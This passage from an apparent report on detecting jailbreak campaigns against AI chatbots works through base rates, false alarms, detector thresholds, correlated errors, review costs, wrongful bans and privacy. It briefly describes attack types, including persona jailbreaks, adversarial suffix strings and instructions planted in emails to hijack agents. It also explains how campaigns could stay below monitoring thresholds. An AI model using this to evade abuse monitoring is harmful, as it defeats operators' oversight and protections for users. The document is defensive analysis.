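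Timing is the second view here. Millions of people like the same football club, and millions are online at nine in the morning. But two strangers will rarely like the same series of obscure pages within minutes of each other, and a thousand strangers almost never will.

In one month, SynchroTrap found more than two million malicious accounts in 1,156 large campaigns, across five kinds of activity that included page likes, Instagram follows and logins. Facebook staff checked samples by hand and found a precision of at least 99% for each kind. No one knew how many malicious accounts there were in total, so these figures don't give a detection rate. The campaigns averaged well over a thousand accounts each, and the method may be much less reliable for a group of five.

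This kind of evidence can work even when the content is innocent. Researchers later used connections between accounts to identify botnet accounts that had posted nothing malicious. The same method might detect a jailbreak campaign whose replies all look like ordinary programming help, and value labels would add little evidence.

The accounts that copied Claude for Alibaba probably left traces like these, since many replacement accounts would have become busy at about the same time after Anthropic's bans. But the method needs several accounts to compare, so it won't work if Kriminal sends all its customers' requests through one API key.

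Expressed values are too broad to replace the pages and internet addresses that SynchroTrap uses to match accounts. A company using this approach should match accounts on something narrower, such as nearly identical prompts, and use the value labels to decide which groups to read first.

### Why a separate view helps

A little arithmetic shows how much a second view can achieve. Imagine 10,000 harmless accounts and a persona jailbreak campaign. One check looks for undesirable values and flags 2% of harmless accounts and 60% of the campaign's. Another looks for prompts shared with many other accounts and flags 1% and 80%. If the two checks err independently, the results are:

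| Rule | Harmless accounts flagged | Campaign accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Undesirable values | 200 | 60% |
| Shared prompts | 100 | 80% |
| Both | 2 | 48% |

Requiring both removes 99% of the value check's false alarms and loses only a fifth of the campaign accounts that check had found. This is worthwhile, especially since finding half of a group's accounts is usually enough to start looking for the rest.

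The tradeoff gets much worse if the same harmless accounts set off both checks. Suppose players of a game paste in a prompt that asks the model to play a warlord, and 100 of the 10,000 harmless accounts belong to these players. Those 100 accounts could be half of the 200 harmless accounts flagged for undesirable values and all of the 100 flagged for shared prompts. Each check would have the same false-positive rate as before, but requiring both would flag 100 harmless accounts instead of two.

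So the second view should come from a different kind of evidence. A model that reads the same reply once for values and once for tone will probably make the same mistake both times. Payment details or the timing of requests would be better, because people who write about the same subject, such as warlords, have no reason to share a credit card.

Besides agreement, detectors can look for unusual combinations of common behaviors. In *Using Consensus Clustering for Multi-view Anomaly Detection*, Liu and Lam searched for employees who abuse their access and try to look as normal as possible. They clustered users separately in several sources of data and looked for unusual combinations. An accountant who opens engineering files, for example, may look normal in each source, because many people do accounts and many people open engineering files. Similarly, "playfulness" and questions about toxic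 chemicals are each common in a chatbot's traffic, but a playful reply about making a toxin is worth checking. Huang and colleagues' comparison of values with tasks could find such combinations even when no value label is as sinister as "dominance".

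## How many alarms would be false when jailbreaks are rare?

Nearly all alarms would be false unless the detector almost never flags a harmless conversation, because harmless conversations far outnumber jailbreaks. People tend to overlook this and assume that an alarm from an accurate detector is probably right, a mistake psychologists call the base-rate fallacy.

Bayes' theorem gives a detector's precision from three numbers:

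precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate. The top of the fraction is the share of all cases that are attacks and set off an alarm. The bottom adds the share that are harmless but also set one off.

### Axelsson's example

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) starts with a disease that one person in 10,000 has and a test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people. In a population of a million, 99 of the 100 sick people test positive, but so do 9,999 healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being sick.

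Axelsson then imagined a small office network that writes 1,000,000 log records a day. It suffers two intrusions a day, and each leaves traces in ten records, so the base rate is 20 in 1,000,000, or 0.002%. The formula gives these results:

| Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.001% | 66% |
| 70% | 0.001% | 58% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 2% |

Missing almost a third of the intrusions barely changes the precision, but a hundredfold rise in the false-positive rate greatly reduces it. Axelsson concluded that a detector's usefulness depends mainly on how well it avoids false alarms, and that this office would need a false-positive rate below 1 in 100,000.

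He compared this requirement with published tests and found that the anomaly detectors' false-positive rates were several orders of magnitude too high. For several systems, between one alarm in ten and one in a thousand would have been correct. The best signature-based detector in the DARPA tests came close to meeting the requirement, though he doubted the result would hold on real networks.

False alarms remained a problem in cybersecurity for decades. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, applied a typical modern error rate to a network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day. If false alarms made up 0.37% of all packets, there would be about 443,000 an hour. At 12 alarms per analyst per hour, the organisation would need roughly 37,000 analysts on every shift. The number is so high partly because the calculation counts each packet as a separate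 case, though one connection can contain thousands. Erbacher acknowledges that analysing whole sessions is less of a problem.

### Ten million conversations a day

In an invented example, a company's chatbot handles 10 million conversations a day, and one in 10,000 is a jailbreak. The company's detector catches 90% of jailbreaks and flags 1% of harmless conversations.

- Of the 1,000 jailbreaks, it flags 900.
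- Of the 9,999,000 harmless conversations, it flags 99,990.
- Its precision is 900 / 100,890, or about 0.9%.

Catching every jailbreak would raise the precision only to 1.0%. Reducing the false-positive rate helps much more:

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 9,999 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 90% |

For half of the alarms to be right, the detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.009%, or one harmless conversation in 11,000.

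The likelihood ratio is the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate. It measures how many times more likely the detector is to flag an attack than a harmless case. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which concerns predictions of violence by people awaiting trial, calculates that if 3% of people become violent, the ratio must be at least 32 for a flag to be right half the time. If one in 10,000 cases is an attack, the ratio must be 9,999, but the invented detector's ratio is only 90.

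Rare value labels may do better than this example suggests, because a label that hardly ever appears can't cause many false alarms. "Dominance" and most of the other undesirable labels each appeared in about 31 of the 308,210 conversations that Huang and colleagues labelled. Even if all 31 were harmless, that label's false-positive rate would be only 0.01%.

Precision then depends on the share of jailbreaks that a label catches. If one in 10,000 of those conversations was a jailbreak, there were also about 31 jailbreaks. A label that caught half of them would have a precision of about 50%, and one that caught a tenth would have a precision of about 10%. A tenth may be optimistic for a single label, since many jailbreaks don't require the model to sound domineering.

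A longer watch list would catch more jailbreaks but raise more false alarms. Twenty labels of this kind could flag up to 620 conversations. If together they caught 40% of the jailbreaks, about 12 of the 620 flagged conversations, or 2%, would be jailbreaks.

### How rare are jailbreaks?

AI companies publish little that would give a base rate directly, and the figures they do publish measure other things.

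The most useful figure comes from Anthropic's classifiers for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new version, run in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025, flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. This isn't the base rate of jailbreaks, because some of the flags were false and some jailbreaks may have gone undetected. It also leaves out jailbreaks on other subjects, such as hacking.

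But the figure does limit the false-positive rate, which can't be much above 0.05% even if every flag was wrong. That is about a twentieth of the rate in the invented example. The classifier would flag 5,000 of every 10 million queries. If one query in 10,000 was a weapons jailbreak and the classifier caught 90% of them, 18% of the flags would be right. If only one query in 100,000 was, 1.8% of the flags would be right.

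Anthropic (2026) also reports on its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026. The bans cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, and the page doesn't give the total number of accounts, so nobody can calculate a jailbreak rate from it. Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans on appeal, which is 11% of the appeals and 0.4% of the bans. Neither percentage shows what share of the bans were correct, because both people running thousands of fake accounts and innocent users who have moved to another chatbot may not appeal.

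OpenAI's preview card for GPT-5.6, a document about the model's safety tests, lists error rates on deliberately difficult conversations, with a warning that they don't represent average traffic. The GPT-5.5 card describes estimates based on more typical traffic, but these are for how often the model produces disallowed content, with or without a jailbreak.

Researchers sometimes use a much higher rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether a monitor can predict that a model is about to act unethically, assumes a base rate of 8%. This figure comes from an estimate of how many user queries are malicious, which the paper notes is different from how often models misbehave. Even at 8%, no monitor it tested met its fairly lenient standard of catching 75% of the bad cases with a precision of 70%.

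Creo and colleagues' 1.6% for public chat collections is lower, but it includes harmless fiction. Here is the invented detector's precision at each of these rates:

| Base rate | Where it comes from | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | *PreAct-Bench*'s assumption | 89% |
| 1.6% | Creo and colleagues' public chats | 59% |
| 0.05% | Anthropic's weapons flags, if all were right and none were missing | 4% |
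| 0.01% | The invented example | 0.9% |
| 0.001% | A rarer kind of jailbreak | 0.09% |

The same detector can be very good or nearly useless depending on what share of conversations are jailbreaks, which outsiders don't know. A company could estimate that share from a random sample, but if it were one in 10,000, a sample of 30,000 conversations would contain only about three jailbreaks.

### Good scores on test sets full of attacks

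Researchers usually can't test on a company's traffic, so they build test sets, which probably contain a far larger share of attacks than real traffic does. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) say in *JailbreaksOverTime* that privacy rules make testing directly on providers' traffic infeasible. Their collection has 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries, so about one query in six is a jailbreak.

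Their best detector, which retrained itself every week on its own labels, caught 99.7% of the jailbreaks with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At those rates, 0.5% of its alarms would be false if there were one jailbreak for every five harmless queries, but 91% would be false if there were one for every 10,000.

The harmless cases in the test matter too. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) studied attacks in which someone takes control of an AI agent by planting instructions in material it reads, such as an email. They reviewed eleven earlier evaluations, in which attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases. None varied that share.

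One of their own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random attack a higher score than a random harmless case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. At an attack rate of 2%, this detector raised about 12 false alarms for every real one, so its precision, the share of alarms that were real, was 7.6%. Changing only the share of harmless cases that resembled attacks moved the precision between 3.9% and 11.7%. For a value detector, the harmless cases that resemble attacks would be crime fiction and debate practice.

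*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (Stamp, 2022) describes a detector for attackers who misuse ordinary Windows programs, a close parallel to a jailbreak whose replies look like ordinary help. In testing, the detector's average precision was 99.8%. In a separate trial, it caught all 83 malicious commands, some of which it had seen in training, while Windows Defender caught eight. But when Stamp ran it on live commands from many computers, it produced far more false positives than expected. Stamp attributed this to the base rate and advised against sending such a detector's alarms straight to analysts without at least filtering out known harmless commands.

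### Thresholds that don't carry over

The calculations so far assume that the company knows its false-positive rate. Most detectors give each case a score, and the company chooses a threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. To get a false-positive rate of 5%, it can run the detector on a set of harmless prompts and put the threshold where 5% of them score higher. This works only if those prompts resemble the harmless ones that users send.

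In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested how well such thresholds carry over. They tried five detectors with four small open models and twelve families of jailbreaks. Four of the detectors look for jailbreaks in a model's internal workings, and the fifth measures a prompt's perplexity, which is how improbable its wording is.

One detector, MTK, compares the model's internal representation of a prompt with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half of them malicious. The researchers set its threshold to give 5% false positives on Dolly, a tidy collection of instructions written for training models. On real users' prompts, the false-positive rate ranged from 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the model. The other detectors mostly had the same problem. On a second collection of real prompts, the rate exceeded 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model.

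Setting the threshold on real prompts brought MTK's false-positive rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but MTK then missed many more attacks. With Llama-2, for example, its average detection rate across the twelve families fell from 96.5% to 57.0%.

Results for individual jailbreak families can also differ greatly from the averages. With Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for a family of jailbreaks that add an odd-looking string of text to the request, yet it caught only 0.2% of them at the 5% threshold. Nearly all of the attacks scored higher than most harmless prompts but lower than the top 5% of them. With Llama-2, the detection rate for this family rose from 11.4% to 100% when the false-positive rate increased from 5.4% to 7.6%.

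When the researchers allowed only 1% false positives, the best internal detector caught 41.6% of attacks on average. Its actual false-positive rate was 0.4%. If one prompt in 10,000 were a jailbreak, about 99% of its alarms would be false.

They also tried adding examples of the odd-string attack to MTK's reference prompts. With Llama-3, this raised detection of that family from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to about 73%. With Mistral, the same change worsened detection of both the odd-string family and the others. A company that updated its detector after each new jailbreak could unknowingly weaken it against older ones.

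Large companies may get better results than these, because their classifiers are trained on far more data. But the results are too optimistic in that the tests used published attacks and the attackers didn't adapt to the detectors. The results also count attack prompts whether or not the model gave a harmful answer.

Tehabsim and colleagues didn't test value labels, but a value detector would also need a threshold, such as how undesirable a label must be before it counts. The company should set the threshold using its own recent traffic, because one chosen on tidy test conversations could flag several times as many users as planned.

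### Several flags on one account

One flag is weak evidence when jailbreaks are rare, but several flags on the same account could be much stronger. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to a jailbreaker, and the company checks one, two or three conversations from every account. If the detector has the same 90% and 1% rates as before and its errors are independent, each flag multiplies by 90 the odds that the account belongs to a jailbreaker.

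| Conversations checked, all flagged | Jailbreakers per 10 million accounts | Harmless accounts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 810 | 1,000 | 45% |
| 3 | 729 | 10 | 99% |

Using two more conversations makes a nearly worthless alarm almost certain to be correct, while losing only about a fifth of the jailbreakers. This is the best statistical argument for looking at accounts or groups instead of single conversations.

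But the company must account for how much each person uses the service. Someone with 100 harmless conversations has about an 8% chance of getting three or more flags by chance. Among 10 million accounts with that much use, a rule that triggers an investigation at three flags would pick out nearly 800,000 innocent ones. A better rule would compare the number of flags with the number of conversations.

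A more serious problem is that the errors probably aren't independent. If the detector flags a crime novelist's gangster dialogue on Monday, it is likely to flag the novelist again on Tuesday for the same reason. In the next table, the detector still flags 1% of harmless conversations overall, but some or all of those flags come from people whose conversations it always flags.

| Flags | Errors independent | 1 in 1,000 harmless accounts always flagged | 1 in 100 always flagged |
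|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 45% | 7% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 99% | 7% | 0.7% |

Requiring a third flag does not improve precision if one in every thousand harmless accounts belongs to such a novelist. If one in every hundred does, requiring more flags slightly lowers precision, because it excludes some jailbreakers but no novelists.

Real classifiers' errors concentrate on particular people. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes an earlier version of Anthropic's weapons classifiers, reports a false-positive rate of 1.50% on one set of chemistry questions and 26.05% on a much harder set. Even if the errors on each set were independent, someone asking three of the harder questions would be about 5,000 times as likely to get three false flags as someone asking three of the easier ones. A chemist who asks hard questions for work could therefore be flagged several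 times in an afternoon and be mistaken for a persistent attacker.

A single kind of request can also cause false alarms. OpenAI traced a low score for hateful content in its tests of GPT-5.5 to requests to translate hateful text. Its rules allow such translations, and a professional translator might request many of them.

Clustering by meaning could make the false-alarm problem worse because it groups similar conversations. *Clio* reports that Anthropic's classifiers had flagged 60% of the conversations in a cluster of requests for an uncensored novel and 31% in a cluster of role-play with sensitive themes. The paper treats the unflagged conversations as possible misses, and some may well have been. But the flags in such a cluster all depend on whether this kind of fiction breaks the rules, so a classifier that gets this wrong will repeat the error across the cluster.

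Statisticians have a rough formula for how much independent evidence there is in n cases whose errors have a correlation of r:

effective number of cases = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

200 conversations with a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much evidence as 2 independent ones. A cluster with 120 of them flagged might therefore look overwhelming but contain little more evidence than a couple of flags.

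A company can reduce the problem by combining detectors that work differently. Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers that read the text with a probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity. The probe and a text classifier agreed less often than two text classifiers did, and combining them stopped more attacks. But the researchers measured agreement on jailbreak attempts, so the result is evidence that the probe and the classifier miss different attacks. It doesn't show whether they raise different false alarms.

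A company could also wait before acting on a flag. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that when few users are hackers, acting on every signal is costly and ignoring every signal makes the detector pointless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" as a middle course. Waiting lets a company collect more signals about an account, but for the novelist those signals would just be more flags on the same novel.

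Having a stronger model reread the flagged conversations can greatly reduce the number of flags. In Cunningham and colleagues' system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the system finally flags only 0.05%. Anthropic used two stages on a larger scale when it looked for tests in which its models had reached the real internet. A first scan of about 481 million internal transcripts flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found all four incidents that Anthropic already knew about. Almost all of the first-stage flags must have been false alarms, but this mattered little because no person had to read them. A second reading of value flags would probably settle fewer cases, because it is much less clear whether a villain's speech is fiction or a jailbreak than whether a transcript shows internet access.

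### A sudden rise in one value

A company could give each value a weekly profile like those in Denning's model and watch for sudden rises, instead of judging accounts. This would test for a campaign directly, and a single odd conversation wouldn't matter.

If "dominance" appears an average of 31 times a week and the appearances are independent, the weekly count follows a Poisson distribution with a standard deviation of about 5.6, the square root of 31. A count of 41 or more would happen by chance in about 5% of weeks.

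That might be acceptable for one label, but if all 3,307 labels had the same average and threshold, the company would get about 160 false alarms a week. This is called multiple testing. The more labels the company checks, the more will look unusual by luck. The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence before raising each alarm. This table shows the count a label must reach to raise an alarm if the company wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm in a given week.

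| Labels tested | Count needed | Extra appearances needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 10 |
| 10 | 47 | 16 |
| 3,307 | 58 | 27 |

If the company accepted about one false alarm every nine weeks, 25 extra appearances would be enough for the full list. A watch list of ten bad labels needs only 16, but it leaves out every value the company didn't think to include.

Such an alarm would also be worth investigating. If a campaign adds 25 jailbreak conversations to the usual 31, and those 31 are all harmless, 45% of the conversations it flags are jailbreaks, about 50 times the precision of the single-conversation detector.

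Grouping labels can make a campaign easier or harder to detect. If a campaign's replies are split evenly between "dominance" and two near-synonyms that are just as common, it takes about 75 conversations for each label to appear 25 extra times. Adding the three counts together reduces this to about 40 conversations, because the random variations partly cancel out. But if the company groups a dozen labels and the campaign affects only one, the campaign can reach about 77 conversations before anyone notices, instead of 25.

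Sampling makes small campaigns much harder to detect. If the 31 appearances come from a 1% sample of the traffic, a campaign needs about 2,500 conversations a week to add 25 to the count, assuming every conversation gets the label "dominance". If only half do, it needs about 5,000.

If all the traffic were labelled, the count would average 3,100 a week. If it followed a Poisson distribution, its standard deviation would be about 56, and an equally strict test would notice a campaign of roughly 220 conversations. But real traffic comes in bursts, so the count varies much more than the Poisson distribution predicts. For example, a popular new game about warlords could, within a few weeks, bring thousands of people who want a domineering character, and their conversations wouldn't be independent.

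Suppose the underlying rate of "dominance" typically moves up or down by 30% from week to week. This is how large a campaign would have to be to stand out by about four standard deviations:

| | 1% of traffic sampled | All traffic labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Steady traffic | 2,500 conversations | 220 |
| Bursty traffic | 4,300 | 3,700 |

Labelling a hundred times as many conversations hardly helps in bursty traffic, because the extra labels make the measurement of a burst more accurate but don't show what caused it. The figures for bursty traffic are also probably too low, since large bursts tend to be more common than a bell curve would predict.

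The company would do better to find out what normally causes the bursts. Several months of data would show how much each label's frequency varies. Counting "dominance" separately for each kind of task would keep a popular game from hiding a rise in another kind. The company could also count accounts instead of conversations. A user who writes forty warlord stories would then count only once, but so might a reseller like Kriminal.

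## What does a false alarm cost, and who bears it?

A false alarm takes up some of a company reviewer's time, but most of the other harm falls on people outside the company. A stranger may read an innocent user's private conversation, and the user may lose an account they need for work. If false alarms keep reviewers from noticing a real attack, its victims suffer too.

### From flag to outcome

Reviewing false alarms can cost far more than the clustering. *Clio* estimates that clustering 100,000 conversations costs $48.81 at 2024 prices. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour and spends ten minutes on each flagged conversation, each review costs $10. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of the 100,000 conversations would create 1,000 unnecessary reviews, at a cost of $10,000.

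*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues) describes how Anthropic reviewed accounts that used Claude to operate a computer. A reviewer first read a model-written summary of the account's activity. If the summary suggested a violation, the reviewer read the requests it cited and a random sample of others. Anthropic acted against the account only if the reviewer confirmed the violation.

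A false alarm caught at the summary does little harm. One caught at the next step takes more time, and by then the reviewer has read the user's own words. The random sample is a useful check because a model that has misclassified an account will probably cite the requests that best support its mistake. If the reviewer makes the same mistake, the user may lose the account.

### When is it worth acting?

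A simple rule is to act on a flag when the expected harm from ignoring it is greater than the expected cost of acting against an innocent person:

p × M > (1 − p) × F

p is the probability that the flagged user is abusing the model, M is the cost of missing the abuse, and F is the cost of a false alarm. Rearranging gives F / (F + M) as the threshold that p must exceed to justify acting.

The cost of a false alarm, F, depends on the action taken in response. In this invented example, an unstopped jailbreaker does $2,000 of harm on average, an unnecessary review costs $10, and a wrongful ban costs $1,000. The detector has a precision of 0.9%, as in the earlier example with 10 million conversations a day.

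| | Human review | Automatic ban |
|---|---|---|
| Act if p is above | 0.5% | 33% |
| Expected harm from ignoring the flag | $18 | $18 |
| Expected cost of acting against an innocent user | $9.91 | $991 |
| Decision | Review | Don't ban |

The same flag justifies a review but comes nowhere near justifying a ban.

Some alarms would pass the 33% threshold. A sudden rise in "dominance" could have a precision of 45%, so under the rule the company would ban everyone involved, although 55 of every 100 would be innocent. That would be a bad decision, because the rule is based on a choice between banning and doing nothing, and the company could review the accounts first. If reviewers are always right and the delay does no harm, a $10 review is worthwhile as long as (1 − p) × $1,000 is more than $10, which is true until p reaches 99%. An automatic ban therefore makes sense only if the company is almost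 certain, or if serious harm could happen before anyone can review the accounts.

The answer also depends heavily on M, which nobody can measure well. If the company fears a weapon that would do $10 million of damage, the threshold for a ban falls to 0.01%, and the company would ban about 10,000 innocent chemists to stop one attacker. The rule is based on the total cost, regardless of who bears it.

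Reviewers' time is limited too. The hypothetical detector raises about 100,000 flags a day. At ten minutes each, checking them all would take about 2,100 people working eight-hour days. Each review is worthwhile on its own, but a company with 50 reviewers must leave most flags unread, and some of those will be real attacks.

### Reviewers who see mostly false alarms

Security operations centres, the teams that check alarms about possible break-ins on a network, have dealt with false alarms for decades. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied a centre that had 115 million alerts in four years, about 79,000 a day. Its records contain 227 real attacks over two decades.

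For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres and interviewed 21. One analyst told them, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives", but the team still had to look at the alarms.

That figure is one person's estimate from a small study, mostly of British teams, and it doesn't mean the software was wrong 99% of the time. Alahmadi and colleagues distinguish false alarms, where there was no security event, from benign triggers, where the software correctly finds what it was looking for but the cause is innocent. They attribute most of the supposed false positives to benign triggers. One analyst had a customer that apparently sold a folding "drop table", and every sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data from a database.

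A villain's speech labeled "dominance" can also trigger a false alarm. The label is correct and the user has done nothing wrong, so more accurate labels wouldn't prevent the alarm. The reviewer needs context, such as the user's months of work on the same novel.

Too many alarms can make people stop responding to them. In 2013 criminals stole customers' card data from the US retailer Target, which had recently installed a $1.6 million detection system. The system found the malware, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The system could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had turned that feature off. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the staff in Minneapolis may have distrusted the alarm. They say security teams commonly turn off automatic deletion because they don't trust their alarms enough to let software act on them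 and risk disrupting the business.

Analysts can also err by reporting too many alarms. One interviewee said that most analysts who monitor other companies' networks report a lot of alarms because they are afraid not to. A reviewer at an AI company might likewise confirm doubtful flags for fear of missing an attack, and the user would suffer the consequences.

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested how false alarms affect people's judgment. Volunteers at a university sorted 50 simulated alarms about accounts that had logged in from two distant cities within a short time. Half of one group's alarms were false, compared with 86% of the other's.

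| Median result | 50% false | 86% false |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks caught | 83% | 86% |
| Escalated alarms that were real | 80% | 33% |
| Minutes taken | 13.4 | 18.8 |

The base rate, rather than worse judgment, explains most of the fall from 80% to 33%. Someone who escalates 80% of real attacks and 20% of false alarms would score 80% in the first group and 39% in the second without being any less careful. Both groups also judged about three quarters of their alarms correctly. The clearer burden is the extra time, about 40% more for the same number of alarms.

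Each session lasted about an hour, so the experiment can't show how months of this work would affect a reviewer. In an earlier experiment with phishing emails, people caught fewer attacks only when 99% of the alarms were false. A reviewer who relied on the invented detector would see that proportion of false alarms every day.

### Clustering the false alarms

Clustering can also help a company find out why its false alarms occur. Julisch's *Mining Alarm Clusters to Improve Alarm Handling Efficiency* began with a request from an IBM division that was struggling with thousands of alarms a day. Julisch grouped similar alarms so that analysts could find and fix the cause of each group. A single misconfigured machine, for example, might set off the same alarm thousands of times. In *Clustering intrusion detection alarms to support root cause analysis* (2003), Julisch argued that a few root causes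 account for about 90% of alarms.

This is a safer use of clustering than looking for attackers because it doesn't involve accusing anyone. A badly drawn cluster wastes some of an engineer's time and does little other harm.

Anthropic used Clio in a similar way to check its safety classifiers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave each conversation in a random sample a concern score from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation across clusters was 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The concern scores therefore account for only about half of the variation in flag rates (0.71 squared is about 0.5). The clusters worth examining were those with a high concern score and a low flag rate, or the reverse.

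Some clusters had many flags but low concern scores. They included requests for help with resumes and job applications, which the classifiers may have flagged because resumes are full of personal information, which is also common in banned attempts to track people. The classifiers also wrongly flagged programmers asking about security or networking, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing their creatures' combat statistics.

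A value detector would probably flag different people by mistake. Replies about a resume would mostly express "professionalism", so it probably wouldn't flag job applicants. It might still flag the Dungeons & Dragons players, but for asking Claude to play a tyrant rather than for listing how much damage a sword does.

Other clusters had high concern scores but few flags. In the role-play cluster, for example, the classifiers flagged only 31% of conversations. The classifiers also often missed translations of sexually explicit text, which Anthropic's rules forbid. But a missed flag doesn't mean the user got anything harmful, since Claude may have refused.

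This check treats Sonnet's scores as correct. Where Sonnet and the classifiers disagree, Sonnet may be wrong, and the comparison can't reveal mistakes they share.

*Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of network detection rules, found that broad rules, which match a general characteristic in the hope of catching more attacks, significantly increase analysts' workload. A rule that flagged "dominance" wherever it appeared would be broad in this sense. The study found the same effect for rules that don't distinguish successful attacks from failed ones.

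### Wrongful bans and appeals

Anthropic published figures on bans and appeals in *Platform Security* (2025) and in the August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026 editions of *System Trust and Reporting*.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
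| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

In the first half of 2026, bans rose about eightfold and successful appeals about 25-fold. Appeals equaled about 3.5% of bans in both of the last two periods, so a higher appeal rate doesn't explain why successful appeals rose faster than bans. A larger share of the bans may have been wrong, perhaps because of a single faulty rule, or Anthropic may have become more willing to reverse its decisions. The figures don't show how many of those 42,000 accounts Anthropic had wrongly linked to jailbreaks.

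One wrongful suspension can affect many people. In April 2026 Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology company. Employees lost access to important workflows and data, according to the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026). Belo's chief technology officer, Pato Molina, complained that the company had received no warning and could appeal only through a Google Form. In the notice quoted by NDTV, Anthropic attributed the suspension to "a high volume of signals" from automated systems and said a review had followed. Anthropic later restored the accounts, and Tom's Hardware reported that the only apparent explanation was a false positive.

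Nobody outside Anthropic knows what the signals were, or whether they had anything to do with jailbreaks. But if the notice was accurate, this case shows that a review doesn't always prevent a wrongful suspension. F can also vary widely. If losing access cost Belo $1,000 per account, F would be at least $60,000, and the threshold for an automatic ban in the earlier example would rise from 33% to 97%.

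Anthropic's support page now says that members of a suspended organisation can click a button to request a review, but warns that replies to appeals are slower than normal. The page also says that warnings to API customers depend on violations across the whole API account. A few users of a company's app could therefore cause the company to receive a warning, and a ban would affect all its other customers.

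Even a careful reviewer may not be able to tell a user what they did wrong. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security operations centre real alarms from their own network. The employees judged 83% of the cases correctly but could rarely give a correct justification. A user who receives only a vague reason for a ban has little to argue against in an appeal.

### Why Anthropic doesn't ban people over clusters alone

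Anthropic's 2024 policy was to take no automatic action based on clusters alone, partly because a suspicious cluster may include users who have broken no rules.

Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) is meant to help outside researchers interpret results from Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. It reports that in the original tests, about 3% of conversations didn't clearly fit the description of their cluster. If each conversation in a cluster of 1,000 came from a different account, banning all 1,000 accounts would affect about 30 people whose conversations didn't fit.

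The descriptions also tend to "assume the worst". The instructions Claude follows when writing them slightly favour clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour, so ordinary legal guidance may be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". This helps find problems, but it makes the descriptions dangerous grounds for a ban. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, so a user might be in a suspicious group in one run and a harmless one in the next without having done anything new.

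The 3% figure comes from clusters based on what conversations were about. Anthropic warns that it doesn't apply to clusters based on judgments of the model's behaviour, and identifying which values a model expresses requires such a judgment.

Anthropic's later publications are consistent with the 2024 policy but don't restate it. In 2025 Anthropic described classifiers as tools that help it decide when to act against users, and listed the clustering tool under monitoring. In August 2026 it wrote that when research with the tool finds violations, it shares the grouped data with its safety team for review. So people still seem to check clusters before Anthropic bans anyone.

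Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts a day in the first half of 2026, so it almost certainly bans many on other evidence without a person checking.

### Who reads the conversations

According to Anthropic's privacy pages, no one at the company can read stored conversations by default. One way a small group of approved reviewers can get access is through a flag from an automated safety system. A false alarm can therefore lead to a stranger reading an innocent user's private conversation. The subject may be painful. For example, someone who asks Claude to play a domineering character might be rehearsing a confrontation with an abusive partner.

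Safety runs of Clio lack the privacy protections of research runs, because investigators may be looking for a small group and need to find its accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* says that only a few authorised staff can see the results. Users must therefore trust those staff and the rules they follow. Computing costs are too low to protect privacy by limiting these runs, since at the 2024 price a company could cluster 10 million conversations a day for about $4,900.

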